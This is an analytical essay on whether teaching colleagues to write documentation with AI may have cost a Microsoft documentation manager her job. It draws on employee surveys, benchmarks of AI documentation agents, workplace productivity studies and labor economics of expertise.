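Some of the team also taught thousands of employees across Microsoft how to write prompts, the instructions people give to an AI system. They are the closest known counterparts to Williams because they were also content specialists teaching colleagues to use AI, and the article presents the teaching as a success for them. But they taught prompting in general, which wouldn't normally lead an engineer to start writing the IT department's announcements, whereas Williams's students were learning to produce documentation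 for the products they built.

The article is promotional. It appears on a Microsoft site that invites large customers to arrange meetings with the company's experts, and it would be unlikely to feature an employee who still feared for her job. It dates from January 2025, before that year's layoffs and those of 2026, so it can't show whether the team's confidence was justified.

In June 2026 Coleman told employees that 71% of them had taken part in Microsoft's internal survey, according to LatestLY's *Microsoft HR Chief Amy Coleman Promises Greater Transparency Amid Employee Concerns*. The "Thriving" score, which measures whether people feel energized and empowered and find their work meaningful, had risen three points to 79. Coleman acknowledged that many employees had written of uncertainty and pressure as their work changed. Ratings of managers got worse in several areas, and the score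 for coaching people through daily challenges fell five points to 76, according to IBTimes UK.

These results make it unlikely that most employees found work "joyless" in the spring of 2026, but they are compatible with the open letter. A 71% response rate in a workforce of 223,000 means about 158,000 people responded. If one in twenty of them found the job demoralizing, that would be nearly 8,000 employees. The survey also came before the July and September layoffs and the October exit offer, any of which could have lowered morale.

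The published survey results contain no separate figure on fear of losing a job to AI. According to SightsIn Plus, employees criticized Microsoft for leaving the answers to one question out of the main report. That question asked whether they were getting a "good deal", meaning whether their pay matched their workload. The survey covers current staff, so it excludes people the company has already laid off.

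### Who speaks and who stays silent

Individual posts give a more varied picture than the letter or the promotional article. *Microsoft Workforce Buyouts Amid Record Revenue* (Tsai, 2026) collects several of them. One anonymous writer said they resigned from Microsoft in June, after eight years there over two periods, because of constant reorganizations, trivial work and poor career prospects. They claimed to have done almost nothing in the last six months and expected to be laid off eventually. The passage Tsai quotes doesn't mention AI. It describes too little work, while the signatories of the open letter complain of too much, though both can be true in a company of this size.

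Tsai also quotes Dare Obasanjo, who repeated a story about a Microsoft employee with top performance ratings whose manager had advised taking a buyout. The story is second-hand and would be hard to check. Obasanjo also applied the spring program's 30% acceptance rate to the 60,000 people eligible in October and concluded that Microsoft needed 18,000 people to leave. The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion is a guess about the company's plans. Microsoft expected only a fraction of the eligible employees to accept, according to a Seattle Times report that Tsai also quotes.

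Even if every post is honest, readers can get a false impression of how common layoffs are. Suppose that 1,000 Microsoft employees teach colleagues to use AI, and the company lays off 20 of them. Ten of the 20 write about it publicly, and about ten of the 980 who keep their jobs write about how well the teaching went. About half of the posts then describe a layoff, although 98% of the teachers still have their jobs. The press and social media add to the false impression by sharing the sad stories more often.

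What We Will, an advocacy group, has scheduled an online call for December 7 to discuss the exit offer, layoffs and accountability for AI. Its announcement, *Microsoft Workers Solidarity Call*, addresses people who are "anxious about your job security" and includes a discussion group called "Organizing Your Anger". The call may be very useful to those who join, but their views would be a poor sample of opinion at Microsoft because support groups attract worried employees in particular.

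Other pressures instead favor positive accounts. Current employees have reason not to criticize their employer under their own names, which may be why the open letter is signed collectively. Microsoft also wants its staff to speak well of it. Bishop (2026), in *Internal memos*, reported on September 24 that Nadella wanted employees to play a bigger part in telling the company's story. Microsoft will probably be more willing to help an employee publish a positive account of AI at work than a doubtful one.

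People who have been laid off may also be legally restricted in what they can say, because many employers pay severance only to those who sign an agreement, and these agreements often limit what they may say about the company. It is unclear what Microsoft's agreements contain, or whether Williams signed one. If she did, the lack of any accusation in her reported farewell would be weak evidence of what she believes. She might also have written warmly because she was fond of her colleagues, or because they could help with references and job leads. West, who resigned and so probably had no severance to lose, was much more direct about AI.

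## How well AI writes technical documentation

West didn't trust language models to make decisions, but in the process Williams was reportedly teaching, the model writes a draft and an engineer makes the decisions. This process can replace more of a professional writer's work if the drafts are good and need little correction. In tests published in 2026, AI agents rarely described features that don't exist, but they often left out something the reader needed or got a detail wrong.

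### From a product change to a published page

A hypothetical program locks company laptops after a period without use. Administrators following its documentation set `IdleTimeout` to 15 to lock a laptop after 15 minutes. In one change, an engineer renames the setting `LockDelay` and switches its unit from minutes to seconds. The new version ignores the old name.

The engineer submits this as a pull request, a proposed change to the code that colleagues review before it becomes part of the product. An AI agent can read the request and judge whether any page needs an update. The agent might wrongly treat the rename as internal and do nothing, or document a change that no customer will notice. A person can overrule the agent, but a missing edit is harder to spot than an unnecessary one because there is nothing to review.

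Next, the agent searches the code, the specification and the existing pages, and adds what it finds to the model's input. The engineer can add notes about the reason for the change. If the search finds the new name but misses the line of code that counts in seconds, nothing in the input shows that the unit is different. Good source material can matter more than a stronger model. In *When LLMs Lag Behind* (2026), a study of models writing code for software interfaces that had changed, structured documentation improved the results more than a larger model did.

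The model then writes, "To lock a laptop after 15 minutes, set `LockDelay` to 15." The name is right and the sentence reads well, but the laptop will lock after 15 seconds. The draft also doesn't warn administrators who upgrade that their configuration still contains the old name and their laptops may stop locking.

Someone now has to check the facts. A model can do part of this by comparing each statement with its source. *Automating API Documentation from Crowdsourced Knowledge* (2026) describes a system that extracts facts about programming interfaces from online posts, uses a model to check each one against the post, and discards those that fail. For the laptop page, this check would work only if the sources included the line of code that sets the unit. An automated test is more dependable because it runs the program. It sets `LockDelay` to 15 on a test laptop, waits one minute, and reports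 an error if the laptop has already locked. But a test on a newly installed laptop would not reveal the missing upgrade warning. The engineer who changed the unit would probably also notice the mistake in the unit if they read the page carefully.

An editor corrects the number to 900, adds the warning, and puts it where administrators will see it when they upgrade. A model can suggest shorter wording, and simpler software can check that the page follows house rules. *Linting Style and Substance in READMEs* (2026) compared a rule-based checker with four language models on READMEs, the introductory pages of software projects. The checker caught several problems that all four models missed, including promotional or vague language.

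Once a person approves the page, other software builds and publishes it. If the page goes online before customers receive the new version, they will look for a setting they don't have.

A page can also become wrong later without anyone editing it. Microsoft's *How Drasi used GitHub Copilot to find documentation bugs* (2026) points out that renaming a configuration file makes the software build fail at once, while a page with the old name stays online until a user complains. In February 2023, a change at YouTube broke the video downloader youtube-dl. Its developers fixed the fault the next day but released no new stable version, so the update command in the README kept giving users the broken one. Gao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Does My README File Need To Be Updated?*, counted 670 problem reports over the next three and a half months, 518 of them about this failure.

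### The 2023 writing experiment

An early controlled experiment found that AI saved professionals a lot of time on writing tasks. In January and February 2023, for *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Noy and Zhang gave 453 college-educated professionals two writing tasks each, such as a press release, a short report or a delicate email. Between the tasks, they told a random half to sign up for ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, and let them use it for the second task. The other half signed up for an unrelated editing program, so that both groups had a similar interruption. Experienced professionals graded the texts without knowing which group had written them.

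The control group averaged 27 minutes on the second task. The ChatGPT group took 11 minutes less, a saving of about 40%, and its texts were 18% higher in quality. People with low grades on the first task improved in both speed and quality, while those with high grades kept their grades and worked faster. Most participants changed little in the AI's text. A third of the ChatGPT group reported submitting ChatGPT's first output unedited. Another 53% reported editing it, but they kept working for only 3.3 minutes on average after pasting it in, and those who spent longer did not get higher grades.

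Noy and Zhang acknowledge that the tasks did not require precise facts or knowledge of a particular company, and technical documentation requires both. Light editing may be enough for a press release in an experiment, but it could leave the 15 on the laptop page. In MIT's *Study finds ChatGPT boosts worker productivity for some writing tasks*, Noy expected smaller time savings in real work because people also have to check facts and write prompts. Two weeks after the experiment, about a third of the participants who weren't using ChatGPT at work said it wasn't useful in their job, mostly because it lacked knowledge specific to their work.

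Newer documentation agents can read a company's code and existing pages, which removes part of that limitation. Later studies grade accuracy much more strictly, but they mostly assess the finished text and don't measure how much of a writer's time AI saves.

### Agents tested on user documentation

*DoGBench* (Liu, Silva and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on instructions for people who use a product, the kind of page that professional technical writers produce. Its 292 tasks come from the history of open-source projects. Each task gives the agent a project as it was before a real change, along with either the change itself or a user's report of a gap in the documentation. The documentation needs an update in 205 of the tasks, and the agent should leave it unchanged in the other 87.

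AI models researched each needed update and listed about 16 criteria for it, such as whether the page explains that later values override earlier ones. Another model then graded the agent's work. An update's score is the percentage of criteria it meets, minus deductions for prohibited content such as made-up commands. An update with a critical defect, such as an unsafe instruction, can score at most 60. In a check of 330 of the grading model's verdicts, 310 matched the human reference.

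The overall score is the harmonic mean 2DN/(D + N). D is the average quality of the needed updates, with zero for any that the agent failed to write, and N is the percentage of no-update tasks that it left alone. The harmonic mean is low if either number is low. GPT-5.5, for example, had a D of 42.0 but an N of 28.6, so its overall score was 34.0. These are the results for 117 tasks whose criteria the researchers kept private:

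| Model behind the agent | Overall score | Quality of needed updates (D) | No-update tasks left alone (N) | Needed updates without a critical defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 Max | 47.3 | 34.1 | 77.1% | 26.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 46.2 | 44.1 | 48.6% | 39.0% |
| GLM 5.2 | 44.2 | 30.1 | 82.9% | 23.2% |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 43.9 | 34.6 | 60.0% | 24.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 41.2 | 27.1 | 85.7% | 24.4% |
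| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.0 | 30.8 | 57.1% | 20.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 34.0 | 42.0 | 28.6% | 36.6% |

In a case like Williams's, the quality of the updates matters more than the overall score, because an engineer who asks for a page has already decided it is needed. GPT-5.6 Sol did best on quality, but it delivered only 39% of the needed updates without a critical defect, so an engineer who published its drafts without reading them would often publish a serious mistake.

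Results for single pages varied widely. GLM 5.2 scored 92.3 for a guide to combining test results from several machines, though it omitted a caveat that the human version included. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 44.4 on a reference page for Jujutsu, a program that tracks changes to code. The model correctly introduced a new type of data but didn't warn that converting this data to ordinary text can fail, and left an outdated entry elsewhere on the page.

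Liu and colleagues also audited 1,267 updates for defects. Of these, 45.5% lacked something the reader needed to finish a task, and 36.6% contained a technical inaccuracy. In 33.1% of cases, the agent had stopped before finding the decisive evidence and filled the gap with a plausible assumption. An agent could leave the 15 in the laptop example unchanged this way, by assuming the unit had stayed the same.

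These results probably understate what an agent can contribute in an office. Each agent had one attempt at each task, with no feedback from an editor, and stronger models have come out since. The grading was also more demanding than a typical review, since lists that the projects' maintainers had approved covered only about 60% of the model-written criteria. The main results include no score for human writers, so a score of 47.3 does not mean that an agent is 47% as good as an expert. Two of the researchers work for Promptless, a company that builds documentation agents and could benefit from evidence that general-purpose ones fall short.

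### Comparisons with human-written documentation

AI does better in studies that compare it with existing human text. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Repository-level Software Documentation via Question Answering and Feature-Driven Development*, took the human-written documentation of 12 software projects and had four AI systems document the same projects. Three of the systems used Claude Sonnet 4, while the fourth, DeepWiki, doesn't let users choose a model. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro then consulted each set of documentation to answer questions about a sample of 480 features. They had to judge whether a feature existed, find the files that contained it, and fill in missing technical details. Gemini's results with the longest excerpts were:

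| Documentation available | Judging whether a feature exists (balanced accuracy) | Finding the right files (F1 score) | Technical details filled in exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.6% | 31.6% | 19.7% |
| Human-written | 63.0% | 68.2% | 28.1% |
| DeepWiki | 56.1% | 57.3% | 26.4% |
| RepoAgent | 69.5% | 71.1% | 30.1% |

Balanced accuracy gives equal weight to features that exist and features that don't, so guessing would score about 50%. The F1 score penalizes both missing files and wrong ones. RepoAgent, which maps how the parts of a program depend on each other before it writes, scored higher than the human text on all three tasks. DeepWiki, which summarizes larger parts of a program, scored lower on all three. Even with RepoAgent's documentation, Gemini got fewer than a third of the technical details exactly right.

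Wang and colleagues also gave documentation to an agent that repairs software. The agent solved 25 of 57 real problems without documentation and 30 with RepoAgent's documentation, so AI-written documentation can be useful even when it is incomplete.

*Natural Language-Focused Software Engineering via Code-Documentation Equivalence* (Eghbali, Liu and Pradel, 2026) studies docstrings, the short descriptions that programmers attach to functions. Its system, Documentary, has a model rebuild a function from its description, compares the result with the original, and revises the description if they differ, normally for up to five rounds. With the small model GPT-4.1 nano, Documentary's descriptions were good enough to rebuild a working function in 127 of 238 cases (53.4%), compared with 34.0% for descriptions from a single request. The extra rounds brought the average cost to about one cent per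 function.

In another test, a model had to predict a function's output from its description. It got 58.3% of the answers right using the original docstrings and 74.2% using Documentary's. Human developers also found Documentary's descriptions more useful than the originals for understanding and editing code.

The human text in these comparisons may have been easy to beat. Programmers often write docstrings in a hurry or not at all, and only 47% of the 238 functions had one. Neither study was designed to compare AI with professional technical writers. The results are good evidence that AI can improve on sparse internal notes but weaker evidence that it can match a documentation team.

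Documentary's own checks were also unreliable. Software tests confirmed only 66.4% of the descriptions it marked as complete. One of its published examples describes a program that keeps a list of websites allowed to send it requests. The description says the list is empty by default, "allowing all origins", meaning all websites. That looks wrong, because an empty list would normally permit none. The description is otherwise detailed and fluent, but the mistake could mislead someone about the program's security.

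### Microsoft's account of its own practice

Microsoft has published rules for using AI in articles on Microsoft Learn, its product documentation site. Microsoft says an author plans an article, uses AI to generate part of it, revises the result and writes the rest. The author also tests any AI-generated code, and the article ends with a note that AI was used. Microsoft acknowledges that AI-generated content isn't always accurate and expects to include it in more articles over time.

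The rules contain no error rates, so they show what the company asks for but not how well it works. They also don't require the author to be a professional writer, so an engineer with the kind of training Williams gave could presumably fill the role, as long as someone checks the page properly.

Four Microsoft engineers have used AI to test documentation that people have written. They work on Drasi, an open-source program that reacts to changes in data. In late 2025 an update to another product broke all their tutorials, and because they tested by hand, they didn't immediately know how bad the damage was. An AI agent now follows every tutorial exactly as written once a week. It found 18 problems in more than 200 sessions. One tutorial, for example, included a step to start a program but no instruction to leave it running, so the agent shut it down before the next step. Microsoft presents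 the agent as labor that the small team never had. Its article includes no count of false alarms or missed problems.

Microsoft has gone further in using AI to maintain support articles for its own employees. In its *AI for Knowledge Management*, a manager recalls that a five-person team used to review about 3,600 articles every six months, which was "basically their full-time job." The new system groups similar support requests and compares their solutions with the existing articles. It recommends a new article if the match is below 40% and an update if the match is between 40% and 80%. It also drafts text, and experts check the changes.

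The help desk's projected savings are 16,000 hours a year. Five full-time employees work about 10,000 hours a year between them, so the projection presumably includes other people's time. The company that made the forecast plans to offer the system to customers, so a measured saving would be more convincing.

### Invented details, missing reasons and the cost of review

AI sometimes invents product features. In *When LLMs Lag Behind*, a model writing code made up an option called "genz-malek" for a function in SciPy, a widely used scientific library. But Liu and colleagues found fabricated content in only 6.1% of the updates they audited, while false statements about real features were about six times as common. One agent wrote that version 4 of Helm, a tool for installing software, uses a new method by default for both installations and upgrades. In fact, software installed with version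 3 keeps the old method unless the user switches it. A reviewer who checked only that the method existed would have missed the error.

Another objection is that a model can read what the code does but not why the engineer wrote it that way. The audit supports this too. An update for the programming library Strawberry GraphQL correctly explained how to select an older version of a related standard. It didn't explain that this let users upgrade Strawberry while keeping an older system that depended on that version. About a fifth of the audited updates lacked such information about purpose or audience. Liu and colleagues suggest that some of these failures may come from missing context, which an engineer using AI could supply.

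Engineers can also know too much to notice what a beginner needs. The Drasi team had told readers to "wait for the query to bootstrap" without explaining how to tell when it was ready. Experienced colleagues knew the command to check this, but new users didn't. A professional writer might have asked about it, and an agent that follows the instructions literally can also reveal the omission. An engineer who reviews a model's draft alone could easily miss it.

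Review also takes time, which can cancel out the time saved by a quick draft. Umbraco, which makes software for managing websites, lets employees use AI for documentation if they disclose it, but its *AI Contribution Guidelines* bar outside contributors from submitting AI-assisted documentation. The company says the guidelines are meant to keep review running smoothly.

Gao and colleagues measured how well AI could direct reviewers to pages that need attention. In an example similar to the laptop setting, the developers of the reference manager JabRef renamed a browser add-on, and the system found the line in the README that still used the old name. In a test on 25,511 pull requests from 714 projects, the best version of the system found half of the README updates that developers had made. At the rate such updates occur in practice, about 28% of its alerts would be correct.

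Fewer than 1% of pull requests lead to a README update. If 80 out of 10,000 do, then at these rates the system would flag about 143 requests, 40 of them (28%) correctly, and miss the other 40 that needed an update. Reviewers would have far less to read but would need another way to find the missed half. The 28% is also probably too low, because some apparent false alarms pointed to updates that developers had overlooked at the time and made later.

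### What remains poorly measured

For Williams's case, the most important gap in the evidence is that none of these documentation studies compares the total hours engineers and reviewers spend on an AI-assisted page with the hours a professional writer would need. A fair experiment would randomly assign similar product changes to engineers with AI, writers with AI, and writers without it, then record everyone's time, the errors in the published pages, and the support requests that followed. *Look Before You Prompt, and After* (2026) draws on interviews with 17 technical writers who use language models at work. Interviews can show how writers use the tools, but they can't establish how much time the tools save.

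Researchers also know little about how well people can use the resulting pages. Many studies use a model as the reader, the judge, or both. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a model gave two sets of documentation the top score of 5, but when the researchers tested both with questions, one supplied all four missing details and the other supplied none. *Standards-Guided and Dependency-Aware Code-Level Documentation Generation*, published in October 2026, calls evaluation a major challenge and proposes grading against explicit criteria from documentation standards. That should make the grades more consistent, but a model still assigns them.

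DoGBench doesn't test agents on writing a product's documentation from scratch or freely reorganizing it. Its agents start with an existing set of pages, so they benefit from choices people have already made about what to explain and where to put it. None of these benchmarks tests an agent on a documentation manager's other duties, such as dividing the work among writers.

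## Why teaching AI to colleagues may or may not cost an expert the job

A documentation department does much more than draft pages, so a good drafting tool doesn't make it unnecessary. Economists who study automation similarly usually treat a job as a bundle of tasks and ask who or what does each one before and after a new technology arrives.

*Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) describes two opposing effects of technology on jobs. Companies need less labor when machines take over people's tasks (the displacement effect) and more when technology creates new tasks for people (the reinstatement effect). Automation can also help workers indirectly. If it makes a product cheaper and customers buy more of it, the company may hire people for the tasks that machines can't do.

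The effect of AI on a documentation writer depends on how it changes the drafting. AI can speed up the task, so that the writer drafts a page in half the time. It can automate the task, so that software writes and publishes the page without human involvement. It can also move the task to someone else, such as the engineer who built the feature. Williams was reportedly teaching engineers to produce documentation, so her sessions would mainly have moved the task to them.

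Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, use the term "expertise-leveling" for technologies that let less specialized workers do specialists' tasks. Their example is the pulse oximeter, which measures the oxygen level in a patient's blood. A medical technician can take the reading alone, whereas the older method needs one person to draw blood, another to analyze it in a laboratory, and a doctor or nurse to interpret the result. The device makes the technician more useful, but it also makes the specialists' skills less scarce unless they can spend the time saved on harder cases.

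The medical technician in this example usually earns less than the people who did the task before, but a software engineer usually earns more than a technical writer. Having engineers draft the documentation therefore saves money only if it takes them little time. It might, because they already know the feature and would otherwise have to explain it to a writer.

### How many writers a team needs

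A formula shows how AI might change the size of a documentation team. Let *d* be the share of writers' hours spent drafting, *r* the share of drafting time that AI saves, and *v* the extra time spent reviewing AI's output, as a share of the original hours per page. Each page then takes writers 1 − *dr* + *v* times as many hours as before.

The numbers in this example are invented. Ten writers spend half their time drafting (*d* = 0.5), AI saves 60% of the drafting time (*r* = 0.6), and extra review adds 10% of the original time per page (*v* = 0.1). Each page takes 1 − 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.8 of the original time. If engineers take over all the drafting instead, *r* rises to 1 and each page takes the writers 0.6 of the original time.

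| Invented scenario | Writers' hours per page | Writers needed for the same output | Rise in output that would keep all ten busy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 1.0 | 10 | None |
| AI speeds up the writers' drafting | 0.8 | 8 | 25% |
| Engineers take over all drafting | 0.6 | 6 | 67% |

The result depends heavily on how long review takes. If checking the AI's drafts added 30% to the original hours instead of 10%, the saving in the second scenario would disappear.

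The formula also leaves out the engineers' time. If an engineer spends 0.2 of the original hours on each page, the company uses 0.8 of the original hours in total, the same as when AI speeds up the writers. But the documentation budget has to cover only six writers instead of eight, which a manager with a target for cutting staff may prefer.

It is hard to predict whether output would rise enough to keep everyone. Customers pay for Intune rather than its documentation, so cheaper documentation won't bring in more orders the way a cheaper phone might. But AI also helps engineers write code. If they release 25% more features and each feature needs a page, the team of eight would need ten people again. The company could also use the spare hours to fix old pages that nobody had time for.

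Williams was a manager, and a smaller writing staff usually needs fewer managers. If each manager led six writers, a department that shrank from 60 writers to 36 because engineers took over the drafting would need six managers instead of ten. However, hundreds of engineers who each write a page occasionally may need more rules, training and checking than a few dozen professional writers, and someone has to organize that work. The task model can't show which effect is larger.

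### How sharing knowledge changes an expert's value

An expert whom the company can't easily replace has some bargaining power. Acemoglu and colleagues describe a firm with a very profitable product that depends on its employees' specialized knowledge. Those employees can earn more than they would elsewhere, which gives managers a reason to make them easier to replace. In an invented example, a product earns $100 million, with $30 million going to the experts and $70 million to the owners. A new tool reduces the total to $95 million but makes the experts replaceable, so their share falls to $15 million. The owners' share rises to $80 million, although the company produces less. Acemoglu and colleagues cite evidence that firms do aim automation at tasks whose workers earn more than they would elsewhere.

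Teaching colleagues has a similar effect on the teacher's bargaining power. Once engineers have learned to document their own features, the company also keeps most of the benefit even if the teacher leaves. A manager deciding which positions to keep will consider what each person will contribute next year, so successful past lessons may count for little. The teacher is safer if the company expects to need more lessons, for example because the tools change every few months or new engineers keep arriving.

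But sharing knowledge can also make an expert more valuable. An editor who knows which warnings administrators need can improve a few pages a week working alone, or hundreds if engineers and AI tools follow the editor's rules. Someone also has to update the rules and handle cases they don't cover. If engineers take over the simple pages, the editor can spend more time on the difficult ones.

*Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) offers a way to predict which of these outcomes is more likely. It distinguishes an occupation's expert tasks, which require specialized knowledge, from its inexpert tasks, which most workers can do. If automation removes the inexpert tasks, the remaining work becomes more specialized, so fewer people qualify for it and wages rise. If automation removes the expert tasks, more people can do what remains, so employment rises and wages fall.

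Two office jobs followed these opposite paths between 1980 and 2018. Software took over much of accounting clerks' basic bookkeeping and left them the harder problems. Their average pay rose 39% after inflation, while their number fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million. Software also took over some of inventory clerks' tasks, such as calculating prices, and left them counting and stocking. Their pay fell 13%, while their number grew from 538,000 to 1.48 million. Autor and Thompson found the same pattern across 303 American occupations. But the study tracks occupations over decades, so it can't predict whom a particular company will lay off.

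The same task can be expert work in one occupation and a side task in another. In *Beyond Job Displacement* (2026), an essay that applies the theory to AI, Autor and Thompson give the example of proofreading, which is expert work for an editorial assistant but not for a professor. Drafting documentation may be similar. It is a chore for an engineer at the end of a project, but a junior writer may have been hired for that skill.

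Drafting is probably the less expert part of a senior writer's job. The harder part is knowing what readers will misunderstand, which warning is missing, and where on the site people will look for it. AI agents often omit such information, so this expertise should keep its value for now. But accounting clerks' pay rose while a third of their jobs disappeared, and an expert could likewise be right that the remaining work is more valuable than before and still lose their job.

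New work could replace some of the lost jobs. According to the MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?*, 18% of American workers between 2011 and 2023 were in jobs introduced since 1970. These jobs pay more because they require new and scarce expertise. Teaching engineers to write with AI is a new task that hardly anyone did before 2022. But Autor and Thompson warn that the people who benefit from new expertise are usually not the ones whose old expertise has lost its value. Williams seems to have moved from the old expertise to the new, but Microsoft still laid her off.

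### The customer-support study

The best-known evidence on what happens when AI spreads experts' knowledge comes from customer support. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2024) studied 5,172 people who answered customers' questions by chat for a large company that sells software to small businesses. They worked for the company directly or through contractors, and most were in the Philippines. An AI assistant read each chat and suggested replies, which the worker could use, edit or ignore. It also linked to the company's technical documentation.

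The assistant was trained on past conversations, and its developer gave extra weight to chats by the company's best agents. In effect, these agents were teaching their colleagues through the software, which could pick up habits that the best agents might have struggled to explain, such as when to ask another question before offering a solution.

The company introduced the assistant gradually, mostly in the fall of 2020 and the following winter. Each agent first had to attend a three-hour online session, but only two trainers were available, and the budget limited the number of users. As a result, agents on the same team started at different times. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared the change in each agent's performance after getting the assistant with changes over the same months among agents without it. During the study, 1,636 agents used the assistant.

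Access to the assistant helped agents solve 15% more problems per hour on average, raising the number from about 2 to 2.3. Less skilled agents improved by 30%. New agents also learned faster. After two months with the assistant, they performed as well as agents without it who had more than six months' experience. The most skilled agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their conversations fell a little.

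Managers chose when each agent would start using the assistant, so the comparison is weaker than a fully randomized experiment. If they had picked improving agents first, the assistant would look better than it was. Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked for this by using the date each team's first member got access, which an individual agent's progress is less likely to have influenced. The estimated gain was larger than in the original comparison. An earlier pilot with about 50 randomly assigned agents gave similar results, although the researchers couldn't identify its original control group.

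Agents who had used the assistant kept some of their improvement during software outages, especially if they had followed its suggestions closely. This matters for a human teacher too, because it means people can keep using what they learned after the source of the advice is gone.

These results suggest that sharing knowledge reduces an expert's advantage. Suppose an expert solves three problems an hour and a novice solves 1.5. If AI makes the novice 30% faster and the expert no faster, the novice solves 1.95. The expert used to solve twice as many problems as the novice and now solves about one and a half times as many. An employer paying the expert twice a novice's wage might start to question the pay gap, even though the expert works as well as ever.

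The researchers don't know whether that happened, because they had no data on wages or on how many people the company hired afterward. They calculated that the company could handle the same number of problems with 12% fewer working hours. It could also have kept everyone if better service led customers to ask for more help. One manager said some contact centers were already giving their skilled agents the new task of reviewing the AI's suggestions and writing better ones.

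The study is now mostly out of date as a measure of what AI can do. The assistant ran on GPT-3, a 2020 model far weaker than those of 2026, and a person had to send every reply. Autor and Thompson compare customer service to chess, where teams of humans and computers were briefly stronger than either alone, until human help no longer improved the computers' play. If support follows the same path, novices' gains in 2020 were a temporary step toward automation.

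### Newer workplace studies

A newer paper, *Generative AI in Action* (2026), reports a similar pattern in a large randomized experiment in customer service at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer. Agents with an AI assistant identified problems faster, finished chats sooner and received better ratings from customers. Ratings rose most for the fifth of agents who started with the lowest ratings, and fell for the fifth who started with the highest.

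The assistant may have distracted the best agents or led them to send worse replies than they would have written themselves. Either way, the company would benefit from letting its experts ignore the tool. Because agents chose when to use it, the experiment doesn't show how much use would be best.

Customer support is only a rough guide to documentation. Support agents solve similar problems many times a day, and their company can count them. A documentation writer may spend a week on one page, and its value depends on the problems it prevents. Acemoglu and colleagues describe a closer case at the electrical equipment maker Schneider Electric. Its engineers used to read sensor data from customers' factories and write maintenance reports by hand. An AI tool now drafts the reports, and the engineers reportedly finish them in half the time. They still correct the drafts, and the economists expect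 the tool to increase demand for their skills. But the economists had no wage data to test this, and they acknowledge that the tool could also bring in more competitors.

Average time savings across many occupations have been much smaller. *From Model Design to Organizational Design* (2025) cites a 2024 Danish study of eleven occupations in which chatbot users reported saving about 2.8% of their working hours. For ten writers, that would be a little over a quarter of a full-time job, too little to justify cutting a position. But the figure predates agents that can search a company's code and draft whole pages.

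### Why employees may keep knowledge to themselves

Experts who think they will lose their jobs if they share their knowledge have a reason to withhold it. Researchers call this knowledge hiding. An employee might refuse to help, pretend not to know, or give an answer that is correct but leaves out the useful part. *Expertise capture in workplace AI* (2026) describes the behavior as well established in research on organizations, and cites recent work linking it to insecurity about AI and the threat of automation.

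Most of that evidence links job insecurity to hiding knowledge, but the link is hard to interpret. Insecure employees may hide knowledge to protect themselves, but people who already distrust their employer may also be more likely to feel insecure and to hide what they know. Surveys may also undercount hiding, since few people want to admit it, even anonymously.

In another invented example, an expert who lost their job would miss out on $100,000 in pay before finding similar work. If teaching colleagues raises the chance of a layoff by five percentage points, it costs the expert an expected $5,000. Unless the reward for teaching is worth at least that much, the expert is better off finding an excuse not to teach, even if the lessons would be worth $50,000 to the company.

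Microsoft has told managers to consider employees' use of AI when they judge performance, so an expert who refused to teach colleagues might be more likely to lose the job than one who agreed. *Expertise capture in workplace AI* describes a similar trade-off. Once a company expects employees to perform as well as people who use AI, those who keep their expertise out of the tools may protect their future position but do worse at their present job.

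The support agents had even less choice. Their employer recorded every chat, and the developer trained the assistant on the recordings. The best agents could withhold their skill only by serving customers badly. Managers estimated that bonuses for targets such as chats per hour made up 20% to 40% of a typical agent's pay, so bad service would have been expensive for the agents.

Technical writers are in a similar position because their job is to write knowledge down. Anyone can read the finished pages, and AI companies can train models on them. A writer can still withhold what isn't on the page, such as why the team rejected an earlier version or which engineer to ask about a confusing setting. Even that knowledge may become easier to collect. *When My Skill Becomes Agent Skill* (2026), a study of how knowledge workers share their expertise with AI systems, cites research on COLLEAGUE.SKILL,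 a system that automatically turns an expert's knowledge into skills for AI.

Refusing to teach also works only if nobody else has the same knowledge. If five writers could teach the session, one writer's refusal wouldn't protect anyone's job. All five would have to refuse, and each would be tempted to accept if the company offered a reward for teaching.

### What an employer can promise

An employer that wants its experts to teach can pay them for it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that companies may need to reward people whose work trains an AI system, because that work now has value beyond the answers they give customers. In the invented example, a $6,000 bonus would leave the expert better off and still leave the company $44,000 of the benefit. If the company pays in advance, the expert also doesn't have to trust anyone. But a bonus for each session could encourage experts to hold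 many short, useless sessions, much as usage targets encouraged employees to waste tokens.

A promise of job security would address the fear more directly. The company could guarantee teachers their jobs for two years, or offer them another role if it cuts theirs. It gives up little by doing so if it already planned to keep them. But the managers who make such a promise may move on, and their successors may face new budget targets, so a written contract protects teachers much better than an encouraging remark. Microsoft's leadership has avoided giving even verbal reassurance. Nadella declined to promise that AI-driven layoffs would not follow the autumn buyouts.

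Larger severance payments would reduce the harm to people who lose their jobs while leaving the company free to cut positions. In the example, a guaranteed extra $50,000 would halve the expected cost of teaching, from $5,000 to $2,500. The company would pay it only if the layoff happened, so the promise should be cheap for an employer that expects to keep its teachers.

Acemoglu and colleagues would go further and change the law. They point out that few employees would willingly train an apprentice designed to replace them, and argue for giving workers some ownership of their expertise when companies use it to build AI systems. This right would be easier to apply to recorded chats or written pages than to a lesson, because a company can list the documents it used to train a model but would struggle to tell how much of an engineer's later work came from one 90-minute session.

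### Whether the argument fits Williams's case

The theory makes it plausible that Williams's teaching contributed to her layoff. The engineers were learning a task from her profession, the company would keep much of the benefit after she left, and her seniority probably made her expensive. But all of this would also be true of a teacher the company kept. Nothing published so far shows that her training sessions led Microsoft to lay her off.

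If the invitation arrived during the lesson, as itmania.hu reported, Microsoft can't have selected her because of what the engineers learned that day. Earlier sessions, if there were any, might have influenced the decision. A company that planned to collect an expert's knowledge and then dismiss her would also have reason to let her finish the lesson, although a fixed notification date for a whole round of layoffs could have prevented that.

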